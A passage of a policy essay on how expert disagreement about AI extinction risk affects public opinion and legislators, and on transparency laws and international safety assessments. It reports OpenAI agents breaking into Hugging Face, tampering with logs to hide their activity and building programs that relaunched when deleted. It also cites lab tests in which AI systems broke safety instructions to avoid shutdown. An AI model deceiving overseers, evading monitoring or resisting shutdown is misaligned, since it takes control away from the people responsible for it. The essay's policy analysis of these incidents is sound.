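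This is good evidence against the fear that talk of extinction makes individuals care less about discrimination or fraud, at least in the minutes after they read it. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open how such talk affects funding and regulators' attention. They also leave open the effect of the disagreement itself, because each participant read items from only one side. In the second round, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance, but the main text of their article reports only the ratings of risk.

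Some campaigners doubt that warnings of extinction mobilise people for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not done so, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find nothing in the warnings that relates to their own lives. If they are right, voters may put little pressure on politicians over extinction even when scientists persuade them that the risk is real.

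An event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to a debate. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about the case he and Yudkowsky make in their book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that a model trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers that 89 members of the audience gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median moved so far because people chose from bands up to 20 points wide, so it could only change in large steps.

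Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The 15 newcomers, who had heard only a little about the subject, changed their estimates most. Nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 points. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

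The figures are weak evidence about the public at large. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys. There was no control group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Soares also co-wrote the survey report. The safest conclusion is that an hour with one persuasive speaker can change the views of people who are new to the subject. An hour with LeCun might change them back, but the survey did not test this.

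### Telling people that scientists agree

A consensus message is a statement of what share of experts agree on a claim. Its use is based on what psychologists call the gateway belief model, in which people who learn that scientists agree first correct their estimate of the agreement, then change their own beliefs and feelings, and finally support action.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) applies the model to AI. In two experiments, consensus messages raised the agreement that people perceived among scientists, which was associated with more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research. The effect ran more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists work together well, and more through hope among people who were confident that they do. Because the messages were about AI that benefits society and the outcome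 was support for research, the results don't show whether agreement about a danger would increase support for regulation.

The researchers also describe the effect on support as indirect, but an indirect effect can be positive even if the message changed nobody's support. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the message's effect on people's estimates of how many scientists agree by the association between those estimates and support for research. That association could exist because supporters like to think that scientists are on their side.

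In the vaccination experiments reported in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, consensus messages raised the agreement people perceived among scientists by about 10 percentage points. People who perceived more agreement also supported vaccination more, but the researchers found no causal evidence that perceiving more agreement increased support.

The largest test of consensus messages was about climate change. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited 10,527 people online and told about a third of them that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Beforehand, participants underestimated the agreement by 12 percentage points on average. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The last column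 assumes that the answers follow a bell curve, and 50 per cent in that column would mean no effect.

| Outcome | Effect | Share of the control group that the average reader of the message exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

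The message has less effect on outcomes less directly related to it, and Većkalov and her colleagues found weak evidence that it has no effect on support for public action. They used convenience samples, in which 68 per cent of participants had a university degree, and tested a single message. Repeating the message for years might have a larger effect.

Većkalov and her colleagues told another third of participants about the 97 per cent and added that 88 per cent of climate experts regard climate change as a crisis. Adding the second figure did not increase worry or support for action. Participants had already guessed it fairly accurately, so they had little to learn from it. The researchers also suggest that 88 per cent may be too low to persuade, since even slight dissent can weaken a message. By that reasoning, telling people that 51 per cent of AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent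 or more would do little to help Hinton's case.

### What visible dissent does

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, come closest to testing how a split among scientists affects the public. In a survey experiment, they varied how much certainty they attributed to scientists and asked people whether they supported an environmental policy. Even modest dissent reduced support, regardless of respondents' socioeconomic circumstances. If the same holds for AI, LeCun can reduce public support for regulation by making his disagreement known, even if he persuades no one that he is right.

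This is hard to reconcile with the 27-country result, in which more agreement did not clearly raise support for action. Both could be true if losing agreement lowers support more than gaining it raises support. Differences in the samples and questions could also explain the gap. Sander van der Linden, one of Većkalov's co-authors, told PsyPost, in *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, that misinformation about a scientific consensus works somewhat differently from messages that affirm it, and that its effects on beliefs are less predictable.

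Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, reported in 2016 on experiments in which participants saw how a panel of economists had voted on several questions. Some participants also read one comment from each side. Those who read the comments were worse at distinguishing questions on which the economists largely agreed from questions on which they were divided, even though they could see the vote counts. A legislator who has read the surveys of AI researchers could still come away from a debate between Hinton and LeCun thinking the field is more evenly divided than the surveys indicate.

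Disagreement also changes how skilled and how biased people think the scientists are. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 847 Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 per cent of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. For each level, participants rated their own belief and the scientists' skill and bias from 0 to 100. Each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on average, so a rise from 50 to 97 per cent would add about 11 points. The same rise would add about 7 points to the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority and about 5 points to their perceived bias.

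Experts can agree because they have found the truth or because they share a prejudice, which would explain why perceived skill and perceived bias rise together. A divided field should therefore look less competent but also less like a conspiracy. The loss of perceived skill supports the worry that people who see experts disagree will conclude that nobody knows. Reactions varied widely, however. About a quarter of participants believed less strongly in human-caused climate change at 99 per cent agreement than at 50 per cent, and 54 per cent of them lowered their belief between 97 and 99 per cent.

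Orchinik and his colleagues gave another group a paragraph on the long history of climate science. At any given level of scientific agreement, these readers rated their belief in human-caused climate change about 2.4 points higher than the control group did. Explaining how scientists came to know something can therefore raise belief slightly more than reporting only how many agree. Participants answered about imaginary surveys and saw all five levels of agreement in one sitting, which may have encouraged them to give higher answers as agreement rose. The researchers did not ask about policy. Changed opinions of the scientists accounted for 9 to 45 per cent of the effect on belief across the three samples.

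### Why climate is an imperfect guide

Between 97 and 99.9 per cent of the peer-reviewed literature on climate change accepts that humans are causing it. Scientists can accept or reject that claim because it is about the present. Extinction risk from AI is the probability of a future event, and AI researchers' estimates of it vary so widely that anyone writing a message about expert opinion can choose which findings to emphasise. The surveys would support saying that about half of researchers see at least a one-in-ten risk, or that most think good outcomes from superhuman AI are more likely than bad ones. The first message would probably raise support for regulation, and the second might lower it.

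Consensus messages work by correcting an underestimate, and the public may not underestimate how worried AI researchers are. People who have mostly heard from Hinton, Coxon and Amodei may think nearly all researchers expect disaster, in which case an accurate figure would reassure them.

*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares American opinions of AI scientists with opinions of climate scientists and of scientists in general. People view AI scientists more negatively, worry most that their work will have unintended consequences, and did not become more favourable between 2024 and 2025. People with these opinions might distrust Hinton and LeCun equally, or they might more readily believe an AI scientist who says the technology could go wrong than one who says it will not. Opinions of AI scientists are less politicised than opinions of climate scientists,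 so party loyalty may interfere less with what people learn from AI scientists.

Većkalov and her colleagues found that their climate messages worked best on people who had not heard them before. Most people have heard far less about AI and extinction than about climate change, and the newcomers at Harvard changed their views easily. Messages about AI might therefore have larger effects, in either direction, than the tiny ones in the climate study.

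### What officials do with expert information

Officials have staff, constituents and colleagues to answer to, so researchers need to test them separately from the public. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators. They randomly assigned each office to receive expert information about AI policy, a story about it, or only background on the think tank. They then counted how many clicked on links, registered for a webinar and attended it.

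Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the background email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. The Schiffs regard the two as equally effective. The percentages are relative, so if 5 in every 100 offices had responded to the background email, a 28 per cent increase would mean that 6.4 in every 100 responded to the expert information. Emails about the ethics of AI did as well as emails about technological competition. Offices in more professional legislatures and in states with less experience of AI were more responsive.

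A click shows interest but doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and the person who clicked may have been an assistant. Still, the result suggests why Hinton's departure from Google and Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got so much political attention. Both are stories about an expert, and officials may respond to one such story as readily as to a survey of thousands of researchers.

For "Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?", published in the American Political Science Review in 2022, the political scientist Nathan Lee surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States. He showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, some of which suited Republicans and others Democrats. Officials moved towards the evidence in both their beliefs and their policy preferences, even when it challenged their party's position. But Lee used findings that experts accept, so he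 did not test how officials respond when one eminent expert contradicts another. He also measured survey answers, which had no consequences for the officials.

Evidence can also change what governments do. In an experiment covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and three other economists invited randomly selected mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. The invited mayors' municipalities were later 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Letters are cheap and raise money, so mayors had little reason to resist them, whereas companies would resist a licence for AI models because it would cost them a great deal.

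Officials seem to be worse than the public at handling uncertainty. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers who attended workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. They paid too little attention to how precise an estimate was, and they changed their views more in response to good news than bad. An official with these habits might treat Hinton's and Ng's estimates as equally reliable measurements and lean towards the more pleasant one.

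Hatz and colleagues surveyed local US officials and found growing support for AI regulation. They note that researchers have surveyed political elites much less often than the public or AI experts. Such surveys can track opinion, but they cannot show whether scientists caused the change, because nobody chose at random which officials heard from scientists. Local officials also have little say over frontier models, which state and national legislators regulate.

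### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could run the missing experiment on about 8,000 adults. A week beforehand, they would ask participants for their views on AI regulation, so that the question did not prompt the later answers. They would then divide them at random into five groups, all of which would read the same neutral account of what AI can do:

1. The first group would read nothing else.
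2. The second would also read Hinton's warning, with his main reason.
3. The third would also read LeCun's dismissal, with his.
4. The fourth would read both, in random order.
5. The fifth would read both, followed by a chart of how AI researchers' estimates of the risk are spread.

The researchers would use real statements of equal length and introduce each author as a Turing laureate. Participants would then say whether they supported a transparency mandate, safety tests before release, licences, limits on open models and a one-year pause. They would also estimate the risk, rate the skill and bias of AI scientists as in Orchinik's experiment, and have the chance to send a real message to their representative. The researchers would ask again a month later, because effects that fade within days matter little to legislation.

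Comparing the fourth group with the second would show how much LeCun's disagreement costs Hinton. Comparing the fifth with the fourth would show whether survey results repair the damage. The results from the fourth group would also help distinguish the three ways in which a split might weaken a warning:

| How people react to the split | What the group that read both scientists would look like |
|---|---|
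| The two scientists cancel out | Support for regulation and trust in AI scientists are close to those of the first group |
| People choose the scientist they already agree with | Average support hardly changes, but supporters and opponents of regulation move further apart |
| People conclude that nobody knows | Trust in AI scientists falls, and support for regulation could move either way |

The effect of the disagreement might vary by policy. If people who read both Hinton and a scientist who disagrees with him supported a transparency mandate as strongly as people who read only Hinton, but supported a pause much less, the disagreement would mainly hinder strict rules.

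With 1,600 people in each group, the researchers would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. They would need about 39,000 in each group to detect an effect as small as the climate study's effect on support for action, though an effect that small would hardly matter to a politician.

Officials are harder to study because there are so few of them. The United States has about 7,400 state legislators. If 5 per cent took part and were split into two groups, the study would be likely to detect only effects of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. Several legislatures could improve on this by running the test at their own briefings. Half the members would hear Hinton first and the other half LeCun, in separate rooms. Members would answer a short anonymous poll, the speakers would swap rooms, and members would answer the poll again. Everyone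 would hear both sides, and the first poll would show the effect of hearing one scientist unopposed. Researchers could later compare the members' recorded votes on AI bills with those of colleagues who had not attended, although those who attended would probably have cared more about AI to begin with.

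## Transparency and reporting laws as a response to divided experts

Several legislatures have passed laws requiring AI developers to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents. Legislators can vote for such a law whether they agree with Ng or Hinton about the risks. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote only that "there is concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks. They gave no probability and did not mention extinction.

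Supporters also expect disclosure to produce better evidence for the next vote. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, argues that SB 53 eases the choice between acting too early and waiting too long, because it makes companies explain how they manage risks and lets the state check what they say. The law took effect in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it faced a real test in its first year.

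### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. SB 1047 had used training cost instead of revenue. The change exempts from those duties a start-up that has raised a lot of money but has little revenue, however powerful its model.

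The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

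A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only in-house. It must follow this framework and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it removed where it safely can.

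Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from in-house use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. Four kinds of event count:

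1. theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees in other roles would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

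Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but owe no civil penalty under the penalty clause.

### What it kept from SB 1047, and who came round

SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and the yearly outside audit. It also extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. SB 1047 had allowed a first penalty of up to $10 million for even the cheapest model it covered, ten times SB 53's maximum.

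In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to technology industry lobbying. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments had addressed opponents' concerns, though it had already passed an earlier version of the bill by ten votes to none.

Several opponents of SB 1047 then softened their positions. Jacobs (2025), in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, reports that Meta called the new law, SB 53, constructive and that OpenAI was encouraged by it. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only hesitant support, openly backed SB 53. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic liked that the law required disclosure without prescribing technical methods. Andreessen Horowitz praised parts of the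 law but thought it could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies. The Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group, thought it might drive start-ups elsewhere.

SB 53 required little new work from the companies, so their acceptance of it doesn't show that they had become more worried about catastrophe. The legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and a company can meet the duty to report on a new model with the "system card" it would have issued anyway. The law also left out the shutdown rule and the liability for open models that Li had objected to in SB 1047.

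### Similar laws elsewhere

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. New York requires developers to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours, and has created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

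Illinois went further on verification by requiring a yearly outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as having no equivalent in California or New York. The other Californian law, SB 813, creates a scheme for the state to recognise independent verification organisations. A press release from its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the scheme as voluntary.

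The EU's AI Act covers more companies, because the Commission presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a systemic risk. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. Most of this evidence goes to the Commission, not the public. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, so the Act goes beyond transparency. But it applies to models that a company puts on the EU market, so an experimental model like those that attacked Hugging Face may fall outside it.

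| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required, though companies must describe their use of outsiders | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
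| California SB 813 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Recognised verification organisations | None for companies that stay out |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $20 billion of revenue could owe $600 million in fines in Europe, but SB 53 would allow only up to $1 million for each violation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice because the big developers operate in all three states.

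### What the first year revealed

California's emergency office does not have to produce its first summary of incidents until 2027. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders cannot tell how many the office has received.

The Hugging Face attack may not have counted as a reportable incident. It injured nobody, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1 billion, which leaves only the fourth kind of event. The agents interfered with logs to hide what they were doing, as Chris Painter told senators. OpenAI could answer that this happened during a test of hacking, and the attorney general could reply that the test was not designed to make the agents deceive OpenAI. On 18 September Newsom asked for advice on changing the definition to include such attacks, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). This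 suggests that his staff doubted the existing definition covered them.

Most of what the public knows about the attack came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, and outside investigators whom OpenAI let in. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained more by investigating, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, after disclosing only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, the public had heard of about a third of them at most. Bonta also says that the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been open, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed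 technical and independent reports and that every major laboratory has the same problem, but no court has yet tested either account.

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. This is close to LeCun's diagnosis, but Bonta draws a different conclusion and wants a court to change how OpenAI works. An official can evidently accept the sceptics' account of an incident and still want the state to intervene.

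The attack did change some positions. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Newsom, who had vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, asked for advice on how to impose one. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked his change of mind to public alarm about the attacks and Coxon's resignation, and noted that he is likely to run for president. Bengio said the attack made him expect trouble sooner, while LeCun did not change his view.

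None of these people appears to have credited a framework or report that SB 53 required. Their staff or advisers may have drawn on companies' published documents without anyone recording it, but on the public evidence a break-in, a resignation and a subpoena had far more effect in 2026 than a year of compulsory disclosure. The legislators who wrote the three state laws seem to have thought so too. In September Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois asked the companies to negotiate an independently verified agreement on the pace of development, because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

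### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that companies set their own tests. Under SB 53, a developer chooses its own danger thresholds and the state penalises it for breaking its framework, so it has a reason to promise little. In February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, and nothing in the law forbade this. Defenders can reply that a company must now publicly explain such a reversal. Outside audits help only partly, because an auditor who checks compliance can find that a company fully followed a weak framework.

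Auditors also depend on the companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In November, four experts who advised Newsom responded to both problems by proposing that the state set baseline standards, license auditors, and consider assigning auditors to companies itself.

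A second worry is that disclosure takes the place of action. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 gives the state no recourse against a company that releases an unreasonably dangerous model. The law also bars Californian cities and counties from passing their own rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco could not copy some of the bills that New York's council is considering. If Congress adopted the same text and overrode state laws, it could block stronger rules nationwide.

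California is considering measures that go beyond disclosure. The November proposals, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. As of 26 November, Newsom had not called the special session needed to pass them before he leaves office in January, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

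Legislators may also be unable to use what companies publish. System cards can run to more than 200 pages, and they are hard to compare because each company defines danger in its own way. California's yearly summary will be shorter, but the office must combine the incidents and remove the companies' names, so legislators will not learn which company had the most incidents. Specialists can explain the longer documents, though many have ties to the industry. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53 and co-wrote the Carnegie study, now works for Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI. The study discloses both moves.

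Sceptics also fear that disclosure is the first step towards heavier rules. Their fear has some support in California, where proposals for shutdown powers and caps followed within 14 months of SB 53. Supporters can answer that governments should tighten rules when evidence of danger appears, as the evidence-first view recommends. The sceptics' complaint would be fairer if the rules could only get tighter. SB 53 requires a yearly review of whom it covers, but it has no expiry date and names no finding that would justify relaxing it. Legislators could meet this objection by letting the law lapse after, say, five years unless they renew it.

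### Disclosures that would bear on the dispute

Lists of safety procedures tell LeCun and Bengio little that would change either man's mind. The table sets out disclosures that might.

| Question that divides the scientists | What companies would need to disclose | Required in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Does good security stop models escaping? | Every attempt, successful or not, with the number of test runs and the safeguards in place | No |
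| Do models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them? | Results on the same tasks in tests and in ordinary use | Only if a company includes this in its own assessment |
| Can models copy themselves and avoid being shut down? | Findings of outside testers with full access | No, though California requires large developers to say how far outsiders took part |
| Is AI greatly speeding up AI research? | The share of computing power spent on automating it | No, but Newsom's experts proposed a similar duty |

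Companies would need to report the number of test runs as well as the number of escapes. If a company reported 30 escapes one year and 15 the next, LeCun could say that better engineering was working. But if it had run a million tests in the first year and 100,000 in the second, the escape rate would have risen fivefold. The company would also have to report which models it tested and which safeguards it switched off, because more capable models or fewer safeguards could explain the rise.

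Newsom's experts recommended a standby power to cap automated AI research but advised against using it yet. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, demands an immediate cap, arguing that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear. Figures on computing power would help officials decide when to impose a cap and would also help test LeCun's claim that progress stays gradual. The figures would be more useful for both purposes if the state announced in advance what level of automation would trigger a cap.

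California's first yearly summary could easily mislead readers. If the emergency office decides that the Hugging Face attack does not meet the definition, it could report no critical safety incidents for 2026, and sceptics might cite that as official evidence that the danger is small. The office could prevent this by also stating how many reports it received, how many it rejected, and why it rejected them.

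## Joint scientific assessments and what they do with disagreement

Legislators who receive 200-page system cards and anonymous incident counts still need someone to explain the evidence, and Hinton and LeCun would explain it differently. A consensus assessment is a single text in which a panel of experts states what its members know, what remains uncertain and where they differ. The best-known example for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Governments agreed to it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

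### How the International AI Safety Report works

The rules for choosing contributors come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Each country that attended the summit nominates one person to an advisory panel, as does the UN. The EU and the OECD also sent nominees. The chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, describes all 96 experts behind the first full edition as nominees of governments and international bodies. Only 33 were, and Bengio, as chair, had the power to appoint the rest.

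For the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the writers sent early drafts to specialists on each subject, then a combined draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They adopted the comments they thought appropriate. The rules do not provide for votes. If the panel cannot agree, Bengio decides, and he has the final say on scope and wording.

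When scientists in the wider field disagree, the writers must report where and why. A panel member who still objects to the near-final draft may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. These procedures formally covered only the interim report and the first full edition, and the British government said they should be reviewed before any later edition.

The writers are not allowed to recommend policy, but they sometimes come close. In the 2026 edition they call contingency planning across several scenarios "essential". They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Narayanan and Bengio could both accept that description, since the writers do not say which mistake is worse.

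Bengio modeled his report on the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, which gives governments much more power over its text. Government delegations must all accept each sentence of the IPCC's summary for policymakers, though its authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. A full IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. Bengio's team can produce an edition in about a year, but no government has to endorse the text. *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks*, an Associated Press story in Idaho Business Review, said that 30 countries, including the United States and China, "back the report". Those countries had nominated advisers, but a disclaimer in the 2025 edition states that the report does not represent any government's views.

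### How the wording on loss of control changed

| Edition | AI systems of the time | Future systems |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Broad agreement that they pose no significant risk | Experts differ |
| January 2025 | Broad consensus that they lack the necessary abilities | Some experts think loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but is severe enough to deserve attention |
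| February 2026 | Early signs of relevant abilities, at too low a level | Some experts think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe |

The first row comes from the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the second from Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 summary mentioned the experts who thought loss of control was likely as a separate group, but the 2026 summary covers their view with a phrase that also fits someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent. Nothing in the text suggests that these experts had changed their minds, so a reader who compared the two summaries might wrongly conclude that the disagreement had narrowed.

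The 2026 edition explains the disagreement better, however, tracing it to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. Some doubters, it reports, think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, while others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. LeCun makes the first argument about language models, and the second is close to Ng's confidence in engineering. The edition also acknowledges that some experts consider human extinction plausible.

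Neither edition says how many experts belong to each group. Bengio and colleagues did give figures on another question, the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI specialist put it at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. Those figures are much more useful to an official than "some" and "others". The surveys of extinction risk are flawed, which may be why the writers did not summarise them in the same way, but they could have printed the spread of answers with a warning.

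For progress up to 2030 they used four scenarios from the OECD and called all of them plausible:

| Progress | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Tasks that take people hours, unreliably and with much human help | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Slows | Useful work as an assistant, with little ability to learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
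| Continues | Many professional tasks that take people a month at a computer | The steady growth of computing power on chips |
| Accelerates | Most or all intellectual work, as well as people or better | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios have no probabilities attached. LeCun and Kokotajlo could each find his own expectations among them, so neither would have to concede anything. But the range helps a government check whether a law would still make sense if progress stalled or accelerated.

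AI has also moved faster than the assessments. The 2026 edition cited experts who gave AI an even chance of solving 75 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by 2030. Five months later the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) put the best score at 88 per cent, on a set that also contains harder problems. Bengio had the same problem in 2025. After his team stopped writing, OpenAI announced results from a new model, and he added a note acknowledging that one was a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

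The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could state that AI had kept itself running despite attempts to stop it only in certain laboratory experiments. In July, OpenAI's agents built programs on Hugging Face's systems that relaunched themselves when deleted. The next edition will need to update the claim about laboratory experiments, although the agents were still far from permanently escaping human control.

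### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although two of the members are American.

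The panel's task is to document what scientists agree and disagree about, without prescribing policy. It published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, and plans to update it and add thematic briefs. The members warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". They also wrote that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems do not yet exist, and that AI systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

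The executive summary does not mention extinction or any disagreement about loss of control. According to a general disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and members need not endorse every point. Readers can therefore infer that some members probably disagree with parts of the text, but not which parts. The panel was more informative about jobs. It compared an American finding that employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others with Danish data showing almost no effect, and suggested that different institutions might explain the gap. It could have treated loss of control in the same way.

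The two assessments are less independent than they look. At least five of the UN panel's 40 members also worked on the International AI Safety Report: Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Hoda Heidari. An official who finds the same warning in both should give it more weight than a warning in only one, but less than if two separate groups had issued it.

### Statements by people who already agree

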